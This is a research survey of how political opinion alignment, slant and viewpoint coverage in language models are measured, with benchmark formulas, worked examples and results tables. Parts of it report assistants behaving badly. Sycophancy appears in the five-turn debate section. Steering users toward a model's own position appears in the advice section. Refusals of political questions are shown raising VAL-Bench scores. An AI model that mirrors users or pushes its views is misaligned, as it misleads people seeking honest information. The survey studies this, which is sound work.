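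This score measures how close a model's single answer is to each person's answer, so a model gains nothing by reproducing the spread of opinion. A model scores best by giving the median answer every time. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two highest scorers, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which may explain part of their lead. Wightman and colleagues also had to drop eight questions that at least one model would not answer, most of them on controversial subjects or specific institutions, so their results are least informative about the most contested topics.

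Current models are much better at estimating the percentages. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and expressed their accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth r respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a poll of r randomly chosen people:

r = V / G

G is the model's squared error, summed over the options and averaged over questions. V is the average over questions of Σ_k θ_k(1 − θ_k), where θ_k is the true share for option k. If every question splits 60/40, V is 0.48. A model that estimates 50/50 on each question has a G of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so it is as accurate, on average, as a random sample of V/G = 24 people.

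On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. Assuming that every answer was equally common was worth 4. Some models may have memorized published results, since Fable was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, a famous American survey, but no more than 79 on any other. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models' training. The models scored higher on these, at 7 to 49 respondents, probably because the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better. On GlobalOpinionQA and on surveys of Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

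Models match survey results less closely when they play individual people than when they estimate the percentages directly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered five Pew questions as a range of imagined Americans, and on three of the questions 97% to 100% of them took the same side. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two approaches on the older GPT-4o-mini, using 84 political questions and 20 demographic groups. Asking for the percentages gave a closer match than simulating 20 individuals in 77% of cases, and the simulated individuals' answers varied far too little.

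*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses GlobalOpinionQA to test a method of the same name, which tries to restore the missing variety. For each question and country, a model chooses relevant traits, such as religion or education, and the method combines them into groups using public statistics. A model then writes several different perspectives for each group. A model answers the question from each perspective, and the method averages the resulting probabilities within each group and then across groups. The method needs no survey answers for training.

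With four small open models, this reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on texts from different communities. The remaining distance on GlobalOpinionQA was still 0.27 to 0.29, larger than the 0.20 between equal shares and the public in the worked example above. Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size, so the improvement doesn't come from accurately reproducing the population's makeup. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for the larger groups, which helps explain why equal weights worked better.

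### What a close match can hide

In Wu and Bodhwani's example, where a model swaps the answers of two groups (80% and 20% yes), the OpinionQA score is a perfect 1 for the whole population but only 0.4 for each group. In general, if w_g is group g's share of the population and the model's overall answer is the weighted average of its group answers, then

W_overall ≤ Σ_g w_g · W_g

Accurate answers for every group therefore guarantee an accurate overall answer, but an accurate overall answer guarantees nothing about the groups.

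Current models usually get the direction of group differences right. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to be sampling noise. In 14% to 20% of cases, the models gave exactly the national figure for the group. When they gave a different figure, it differed from the national one in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time.

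A low score for a group can also be unavoidable. A model that has no information about who is asking gives the same answer to both of Wu and Bodhwani's groups, and no single answer can score more than 0.7 on average across the two.

Scoring each question separately also misses errors in how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of a population supports stricter gun laws, half supports legal abortion, and they are mostly the same people. A model could match both percentages while simulating people whose views on the two issues are unrelated. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this error using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. A model fine-tuned on posts from different demographic groups matched the separate percentages better than a model prompted to play members of those groups, but matched the correlations between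 questions slightly less well. Neither reproduced the human correlations well. Both models were small, so larger ones may do better.

A model can also score well while omitting a minority view entirely. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 over three answers, while the model predicts 0.7, 0.3, 0. If the answers are in order, the OpinionQA score is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95, even though the model never gives the answer that 10% of the group would choose. KL divergence from the human shares to the model's would detect this, because it is infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer that people give. A simpler remedy is to report the model's share for each minority answer alongside the overall score. If the researcher estimates the shares by sampling, a zero may be due to chance, since an answer with a true probability of 10% is missing from 20 samples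 12% of the time.

The multiple-choice format raises a more basic problem, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between A and D. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to written answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they may not. The study used 59 Pew questions about the economy and three pairs of open models, each with a base model and a version further trained as an assistant. The models either estimated the survey percentages or answered as survey participants in their own words, without seeing the options. A model judge then sorted the written answers into the survey's categories. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human shares, for the public and six demographic groups.

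| Model | Estimated percentages | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Olmo-3-7B, assistant | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Olmo-3-32B, assistant | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.14 | not tested |

Equal shares would score 0.27, so the larger Olmo assistant estimated opinion better than equal shares. However, its written answers were much further from public opinion because they were too alike. The assistants also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their true size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

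This is only indirect evidence about ordinary chatbot use. The models were playing survey participants, the largest assistant tested on writing had 32 billion parameters, and the judge agreed only moderately well with an expert (0.66, where 1 is perfect). But the gap between the two columns is too large to infer how a model writes about a contested topic from how well it estimates a poll.

### Whether public opinion is the right target

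Even a perfect match may be undesirable, because the public can be mistaken. Suppose 30% of a country's adults believe that a safe vaccine is dangerous. A model that matched public opinion would tell about three users in ten that the vaccine is dangerous. Santurkar and colleagues similarly warn that a model with a perfect score on their own measure could reproduce people's prejudices, and that a closer match to some groups could mean a closer match to racist views.

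One partial reply is to compare models with the public only on questions of value. OpinionQA doesn't do this. It asks whether illegal immigration contributes to economic inequality, which is partly a question of fact, and how many of the guns in the respondent's home are loaded, which a model can't sensibly answer for itself. Gong and colleagues removed questions about factual knowledge and personal experience from their test, which is an easy improvement. The reply is only partial because a majority can also hold values that others consider unjust. Some of the European questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, and Wightman and colleagues say that most models either refuse these or answer in favor of equal rights. They suggest that this may help explain the lower agreement with religious respondents. That lower score would probably look like good behavior to a supporter of equal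 rights but might look like slant to a religious conservative.

Another reply is that describing opinion is different from acting on it. Wu and Bodhwani note that a system for estimating public opinion should preserve the real percentages, while a tool for public debate might deliberately give more space to neglected arguments. A health official planning a vaccination campaign needs to know that, say, 30% of adults are afraid of the vaccine, while a patient needs to know whether it is safe. The same model can report the 30% accurately to the official and explain to the patient that the evidence does not support the fear. On this view, a test of estimated percentages has a clear right answer even when the public is wrong, but a good result does not show that the model's own views should match those percentages.

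Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe rather than a benchmark, meaning that developers should use it to find out whom a model fails to represent, without trying to maximize the score. Durmus and colleagues also make no claim about the ideal level of representation. Probing for gaps in representation seems the most defensible use of the method for a general-purpose chatbot. The objection that the public can be wrong justifies only some departures from public opinion. A developer can argue openly for a model that supports equal rights in a country where most people don't. It would be much harder to defend a model whose answers on questions of value match those of richer and better-educated people only because of how its training turned out.

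## Measuring whether answers favour one side

To find slant in written answers, researchers have to decide which side each answer takes and collect enough answers to tell a tendency from a chance effect of wording.

### IssueBench

To build *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) began with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real chatbot conversations, including PRISM. They extracted 212 issues from the political messages. Four graduate students then turned requests for writing help into 3,916 templates by replacing the issue with a blank and removing any slant. They kept everything else, including typos, so one template reads "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank.

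Each issue has a neutral framing ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining 212 issues, 3 framings and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates in their tests, which gave 636,000 prompts.

A model judge, Llama-3.1 70B, sorts each response into one of six categories: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, and refusal. On 500 hand-labeled responses, its average F1 score across the categories was 0.77. Merging "only" with "mostly" on each side raised this to 0.88, and the judge almost never confused pro with con. The results therefore show the direction of a slant more reliably than its strength.

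Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral framing fall into one category. Each of the ten models had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues and took a side on 111 of those. Taking a side is sometimes welcome, because 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. But even if all 25 were among the 111, GPT-4o-mini would still have taken a side on 86 other issues.

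GPT-4o-mini was nearly always neutral on the ethics of abortion, but nearly always favorable to gender-inclusive language and to reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans. The phrasing may explain part of this, because "the reduction of carbon emissions" is a goal. An essay about a carbon tax would probably give more space to the costs.

The models usually followed instructions to take a side. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favor of 167 issues when asked to, and against 197, though it often added a point for the other side. A strong default stance was hard to overcome. Issues that drew more purely favorable responses under the neutral framing tended to draw fewer purely critical responses under the negative framing (correlation of −0.58).

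The models also closely resembled one another, except on a few issues such as China's political system, towards which the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were more favourable. Röttger and colleagues tested eight of the ten models in November 2024 and the other two in July 2025, and all ten are now out of date.

To compare the models with voters, Röttger and colleagues used a simple score:

Slant = (share in favor) − (share against)

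The scale runs from −1 to 1. Voter data for 20 issues came from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, and their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. That is a large gap, but the site's volunteers may not be typical voters, and the 20 issues are just those that appeared in both sources.

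As with an average rating, opposing views cancel out in this score, so a result near 0 can mean either balanced answers or divided ones. Democrats score −0.04 on the death penalty because they disagree with one another, while 1,000 carefully balanced essays would score 0.

### The same request from each side

Researchers can also make the same request twice, once from each side, and compare the two answers. This avoids having to define a neutral answer, but researchers must still decide what a good pair of answers looks like, and they disagree about it.

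Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, look for a stable position. They had a language model write 114,745 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia sections with headings such as "Criticism". In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A model judge rates the two answers from −2 (they contradict each other completely) to 2 (they agree completely). If the model refuses one prompt, the pair gets 0, and if it refuses both, the pair gets 2. With s̄ as the average over all pairs,

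Score = 100 · (s̄ + 2) / 4

Suppose a model agrees with itself on one pair (2), contradicts itself on another (−2), refuses one side of a third (0) and refuses both sides of a fourth (2). The average is 0.5 and the score is 62.5.

Three Claude models scored between 66 and 69, GPT-5 scored 26, and a base model scored 7. Refusals helped Claude Haiku 3.5, which refused both sides of 15% of the pairs and got full marks for each of those pairs. They mattered less for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 68 but refused both sides of only 2.4%, although it claimed to lack information in nearly a quarter of its answers. The judge also compresses the scale. It gave 82 to a set of answers designed to be consistent, while people gave 99 to a sample of the same set.

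Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wants a model to help both sides equally well. The test it released in November 2025 has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*, and the grader compares the depth, clarity and tone of the two answers. It also records refusals and whether the answers engage with opposing views. Here is how four imaginary models would do on the two tests, if each behaved the same way on every pair:

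| Model's behavior | VAL-Bench score | Even-handed? |
|---|---|---|
| Argues whichever side the user requests | Near 0 | Yes |
| Defends the same side in both answers | Near 100 | No |
| Describes both sides in both answers | Near 100 | Yes |
| Refuses both requests | 100 | Yes, but with two refusals |

A good speechwriter would fail VAL-Bench, and a committed activist would pass it. VAL-Bench therefore measures consistency, and only the even-handedness test measures slant.

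*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that did not do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company as conceding that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

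*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) applied a similar procedure to 11 models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It graded 12,318 pairs of answers in 16 languages and found 85.5% even-handed. The rate fell to between 60% and 75% on gender, immigration and climate change, where all 11 models did worse. When a pair was uneven, the better answer was 11.5 times as likely to favour the policy in question as to oppose it. The models also hedged more in answers against the policy and refused to write them nearly three times as often. The side in favour is usually the left-wing one on the three worst topics, but not on every topic, since one of them is military operations.

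The level of these scores depends on the grader. Three graders from different developers rated between 86% and 97% of the same pairs as even-handed, although they agreed on which topics were worst. That range is wider than the six-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on Anthropic's test, so the gap is weak evidence that one model is fairer than the other.

OpenAI instead looks for specific faults. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT have no political bias in any direction. The test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and scores five kinds of bias, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. MediaPost reports that three were most common: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several deserve coverage, and amplifying the user's slant.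 The other two, refusing political questions and dismissing the user's view, were rare. The models were close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, and GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that the company's talk of objectivity does not match what the paper describes.

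OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few conversations are political. If about 4% of responses are political, the share that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* reports for conversations, then up to one political response in 400 could show signs of bias.

### Arguments and advice

A model can pass a paired test and still push users toward one side when they ask for advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Advising or Convincing?* with six current models and 220 contested questions, 50 of them on public policy. They first forced each model to choose a side and treated that choice as the model's position. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, to help a user think through a hypothetical case, or to advise a user who faced the decision personally.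 In the last two settings, the user leaned toward one side.

Two model judges scored every answer from −4 to 4, where 4 strongly supports the model's own side. Each question needs two answers, one for a user who leans toward the model's side (score a) and one for a user who leans the other way (score b). Pradhan and colleagues calculated

Own influence = (a + b) / 2

Ask influence = (a − b) / 2

If a = 3 and b = 1, own influence is 2 and ask influence is 1, so the model's position affects the advice more than the user's does. For a model that only follows the user, with a = 4 and b = −4, own influence is 0 and ask influence is 4.

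When asked to argue for a side, all six models followed the request almost perfectly, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and almost no own influence. When asked for advice on public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user's lean, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. In the forced choice, however, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%.

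In the hypothetical cases, the models criticized the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own, and in 16% when it didn't. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not present any view as its own. Probably the most important limit of the paired tests is that a model that can write a good case for both sides may still not be balanced when someone asks what to do. The forced choice may exaggerate how firm a model's position is, but the difference between 46% and 16% would be hard to explain if the position had no effect.

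### Wording, option order and language

A model that answers "yes" to "Should abortion be legal?" may favour legal abortion, or it may tend to choose the word "yes" or the option printed first. Also asking "Should abortion be illegal?" shows whether the answers conflict, but not why. Huang (2026) therefore varies the direction of the question, the printed order and the answer label independently, to measure each one's effect separately from the model's stance.

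*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) also checks for order effects. It uses issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. HARDCHOICES presents two positions in both orders, and each time the model places itself on a five-point scale between them. A model with a settled view should move to the opposite end of the scale when the order is reversed. Nikolaev found that large and small models were often incoherent and rarely declared themselves neutral. The stances they did take were remarkably similar.

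Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion after testing models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. Large models gave fairly similar answers across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open formats. They were at least as consistent as the 165 people in the study, but less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

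Free text varies much more. Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, every model wrote ten passages in favor, ten against and ten neutral, each from a different prompt. The researchers trained a classifier to separate the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral passages between them on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the model's own arguments define both ends of the scale, the result shows whether its neutral writing is closer to its arguments for or against, but not whether that writing is left-wing or right-wing.

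About 88% of the variance in these positions came from differences among the ten neutral prompts within a combination. Language alone accounted for 1.01%, and the interaction of language with topic for 6.42%. A language could move the models one way on democracy and another on gender, but no language made them lean consistently toward one side. Testing a model in English therefore reveals little about how it handles the same topic in Thai. All the differences related to the choice of model together accounted for only about 1.4%.

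Some of the language effect may come from translation, because Amayuelas and colleagues translated each phrase only once. Swapping one English synonym for another, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the position by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. Translation would have to shift the position much more than a change of synonym does to explain the whole effect. The classifier is also imprecise, as its scores for single passages had a correlation of only about 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 between human raters.

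The high figure for wording is compatible with Moore and colleagues' findings, because their paraphrases keep the meaning of a question, while these prompts also change the genre and the aspect of the topic. A news article on the cost of climate policy should differ from a report on new technology, so not all of the 88% is a fault.

### Five turns of debate

Conversation can change the result even more than wording. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 claims, from "abortion should be decriminalized" to "vaccines are safe and effective". Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in five-turn conversations. In the direct version, the user asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence. In the debate version, the user argued without ever asking for an opinion. Each version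 had a user who agreed with the claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided.

A model judge reads the assistant's last reply and decides whether it supports the claim. If the assistant sides with both the user who agrees with the claim and the user who disagrees, Nogueira and colleagues classify it as sycophantic on that topic. The median sycophancy rate across the 13 assistants was 50% under direct questions and 79% in debate. The table shows seven of these assistants.

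| Assistant | Sycophantic, direct questions | Sycophantic, debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |

The paper describes sycophancy as two to three times higher in debate, but the median rate rose by a factor of about 1.6, and only the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick more than doubled. The debate figures may also be too high, because the judge counts conceding the user's arguments as support for the claim, and a person can call an argument strong without accepting its conclusion. Most of the team works for Maritaca AI, which makes two of the 13 assistants, but neither did well, with sycophancy rates of about 80% or more in debate.

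An assistant that mirrors every user can have an average slant of 0, although each user hears only their own side.

### Slant as readers see it

All these tests of free text depend on an automatic judge. In Model Slant, Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and a colleague instead asked people to compare answers to political questions and say which way the answers leaned. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. The Democrats' judgment is more informative, because Republicans might see a neutral answer as hostile, but Democrats have no obvious reason to see one as favoring their side. Prompting could also make many of the models answer more neutrally, and more users trusted those answers.

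Perceived slant depends on what readers expect. An accurate answer about vaccines could look partisan if one party's supporters doubt that vaccines are safe. Readers may also trust a bland answer that leaves out the strongest arguments on both sides, so their trust does not prove that an answer is balanced.

### Single prompts and the public's division

A screenshot of one biased answer proves that the model can produce it, which may be enough to justify a complaint. It is poor evidence of a tendency. Suppose lasting differences between models, languages and topics account for a share S of the variance in single answers, and the rest comes from wording. If a researcher averages over n prompts, the share of variance that reflects the lasting differences is

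S / (S + (1 − S) / n)

With S = 0.12, as in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, this is 12% for one prompt, 58% for ten and 93% for a hundred. The calculation assumes independent prompts, and S will differ in other tests, but it shows why IssueBench uses a thousand templates per issue. More templates don't help with settings the test leaves out, such as long debates or requests for advice.

A model with no slant in any setting may still not reflect public opinion, because the public rarely divides evenly. On same-sex marriage, Democrats on iSideWith split 94% to 6% in favor, a slant of +0.88 (Röttger and colleagues also give +0.96), and Republicans scored −0.24. If the two parties were the same size, the combined score would be +0.32, or 66% in favor. The models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, which greatly overstates this support, while a balanced essay would score 0 and understate it.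 A model with low slant can also cover viewpoints poorly, because an answer can treat two sides equally and leave out a third.

An answer could be balanced and reflect public opinion by making the best case for each side and then reporting how many people support it, but IssueBench and the paired tests would not score the accuracy of those numbers.

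## Measuring how many viewpoints one answer represents

To test whether an answer leaves out a third position, researchers need to know which positions people hold and whether those people feel the answer represents them. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence from the same 1,208 people in the United States. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is probably the most careful test of viewpoint coverage so far.

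### What each participant did

The participants came from Prolific and earned $13 an hour. Quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political party made the sample resemble the US population. Each person received three of the 60 questions at random and did three things for each one:

- They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
- They read answers from eight language models in random order and rated each from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"
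- They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten short statements, most of them by other participants.

This produced 1,208 × 3 × 8 = 28,992 ratings, from about 60 people per question.

The first participants had no earlier statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. The statements for the political questions came from a 100-person pilot. An OpenAI model wrote eight statements for each of the other questions, so machine-written opinions had a small influence on how the study grouped people.

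Fifteen of the questions are political, on subjects such as gun control, tariffs and the death penalty, and come from Model Slant, the study of perceived slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues dropped Model Slant's other 15 questions because the pilot participants nearly all agreed, mostly chose a neutral position or did not care about the issue. The remaining 45 questions come from PRISM and concern work, religion, family and society. Some of these are clearly contested, such as "Should women be mostly homemakers?", but others are not, such as "Are there aliens?" or a request for a tactful way to recover £100 from a friend. The results on the 15 political questions are therefore the most relevant to contested topics.

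### How votes become viewpoints

The researchers identified the viewpoints on a question from people's votes instead of deciding on them in advance. They adapted a method from Polis, an online tool for large public discussions, which groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. An "agree" counts as 1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "neutral" as 0. Suppose two people agree that the government should ban assault rifles and disagree that teachers should carry guns. Their votes are both (1, −1), while a third person's are (−1, 1). The distance between the first two people is 0, and each is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, from the third. A program puts people with similar votes into the same cluster, and each cluster represents one viewpoint. Since nobody votes on every statement, the program compares two people only on the statements both have voted on.

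The program also sets the number of clusters. For each question, the researchers tried 54 combinations of settings, five times each, and kept the result with the highest silhouette score. This score measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.38, so the clusters were moderately distinct but overlapped. The political questions had an average of 9.6 clusters, and the PRISM questions had 7.1. The political questions ranged from 3 clusters on transgender rights to 19 on firing government workers.

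As a check, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared how people voted on statements from inside and outside their own cluster. People approved 85% of the statements from their own cluster and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other clusters, they approved 49% and disapproved of 38%. The program had grouped people who voted alike, so some gap was almost certain, which makes this weaker evidence than it seems. The 49% approval rate also suggests that many clusters are variations on one stance. About 60 people are unlikely to have held 19 really different views on firing government workers, and some of the clusters contain only one person.

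The advantage of this method is that participants' own votes determine the groups. A language model asked to sort the written statements might merge two positions it tends to confuse, and then score its own answers or a similar model's as covering both.

### The coverage score

An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that cluster give it an average rating of 4 or more. With C clusters on a question, and I_c equal to 1 if the answer covers cluster c and 0 if it doesn't,

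Coverage = (1/C) · Σ_c I_c

A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. This version counts every cluster equally, whatever its size. A second version weights each cluster by w_c, its share of the participants who answered the question:

Weighted coverage = Σ_c w_c · I_c

For example, the question "Should the government impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second ..." produced six clusters of participants. Suppose an answer covers two of them: people who want stricter laws to reduce violence (about 61% of participants), and people who accept some regulation but affirm Second Amendment rights (about 5%). Its coverage is 2/6 = 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, while the other seven models covered none of the clusters.

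The two versions can also rank answers very differently. In a carbon emissions example on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' conference poster, 49 people want strict rules, 3 want regulation that takes account of the economy, and 8 want no regulation. The answer from o4-mini supported strict rules and covered only the first group, while the answer from Llama 4 Maverick supported a balanced approach and covered only the second. Both get an unweighted score of 0.33, but their weighted scores are 49/60 = 0.82 and 3/60 = 0.05. In the paper's detailed results for climate policy, a fourth group, apparently of one person, lowers both unweighted scores to 0.25.

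The formal definition says that an answer covers a view if most people who hold it feel represented, but the rule about averages is stricter. If a share s of a cluster gives a rating of 4 or 5 and the rest give 3 or less, the average is at most

5s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + 2s

so an average of 4 requires at least half the cluster to give a 4 or 5. However, a majority is not enough. If five people rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4 and their view counts as missing. The published scores are therefore probably lower than the definition would give.

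### Scores for eight models

The table shows the unweighted scores, after a small statistical adjustment for differences between questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | 45 PRISM questions | 15 political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
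| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report overall scores from 0.35 to 0.41, although their exact figure for DeepSeek V3 is 0.417. On average, an answer covered fewer than two in five viewpoints. Only Gemma's overall score differed significantly from the average, so the order of the other seven models means little.

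A model that covered exactly one cluster on every question would score 0.17, and all eight models did better than that. A model that covered only the largest cluster on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 (0.53) beat that. The models therefore often failed to cover the largest cluster. This may be because people in a large cluster disagree about whether an answer represents them, which keeps their average rating below 4, while one or two generous raters can be enough to bring the average in a tiny cluster up to 4.

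If a view counts as covered when at least one of the eight models covered it, the score rises to 0.69, or 0.77 weighted. Nearly a third of the clusters were not satisfied by any of the eight answers. Merging the answers would not necessarily score 0.69, because people who liked an answer that argued their case might give a lower rating to a longer one that also argued the opposite.

On the political questions, the average over the eight models was only 0.28. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek V3 first on the PRISM questions but last on the political ones, and o4-mini first on the political questions but second to last on the PRISM ones. The weighted scores on the political questions ranged from 0.18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.54 for o4-mini. A single overall score is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles contested politics, especially as three quarters of the questions used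 to calculate it are about other topics.

The rankings depend somewhat on the cutoff of 4. When the researchers repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but typically about 5 of the 28 pairs of models changed order. The ranking was more stable on the political questions alone, where o4-mini always came first.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

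Seven of the eight models also have slant scores from Model Slant on the same 15 questions, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare slant with coverage. Models that people had judged more neutral tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.41. For example, o4-mini ranked as the second most slanted model in Model Slant but had the highest coverage.

This correlation is weak evidence of a trade-off because it rests on seven models. If neutrality and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 36% of the time. The researchers call it a "potential" trade-off, which seems right.

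Their argument that neutrality and coverage are different properties doesn't depend on the correlation. A bland centrist answer can seem neutral to both parties while representing neither party's views. An answer that states several positions strongly can look biased to someone who compares it with a blander one. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 may be an example. Meta reported that Llama 4 gives answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but Llama 3.3 had slightly higher coverage on both sets of questions.

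Participants' agreement with o4-mini's answers could also explain its good result. On carbon emissions, it took the majority's side, and the majority felt represented. If participants give high ratings to answers they agree with, a slanted answer can score well on coverage while describing only one view.

### Predicting the ratings with a model judge

Every new model would need another round of human ratings, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict those ratings. For each prediction, Gemini received the question, a participant's written view, that participant's ratings of the other seven answers, and the new answer. It then predicted the participant's rating of the new answer on a scale from 1 to 5. To save money, the researchers tested only the 15 political questions.

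The judge's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's seven other ratings was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.70, so most of the judge's accuracy seems to come from the other ratings showing whether a person tends to rate high or low. In a test on 250 ratings from the pilot, the judge's error was 0.64 when it was given both the written view and the other ratings, and 1.05 when it was given only the written view. The method can therefore add a model to an existing human study, but it would work much less well on new questions or new people.

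The paper's abstract reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human scores, where 1 means the same order. That figure is much less impressive than it sounds. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions, ranked all eight models again, and averaged the eight correlations. Seven of the eight models therefore kept their human ratings in every comparison. If the remaining model moves by m places, m other models each move by one place, and the correlation is

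1 − 6(m² + m) / (8 × 63)

Even a move of five places gives 0.64. If the judge had placed each model at random, the average would still have been about 0.84.

A harder test is to compare all eight predictions with all eight human scores.

| Model | Score from people | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
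| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

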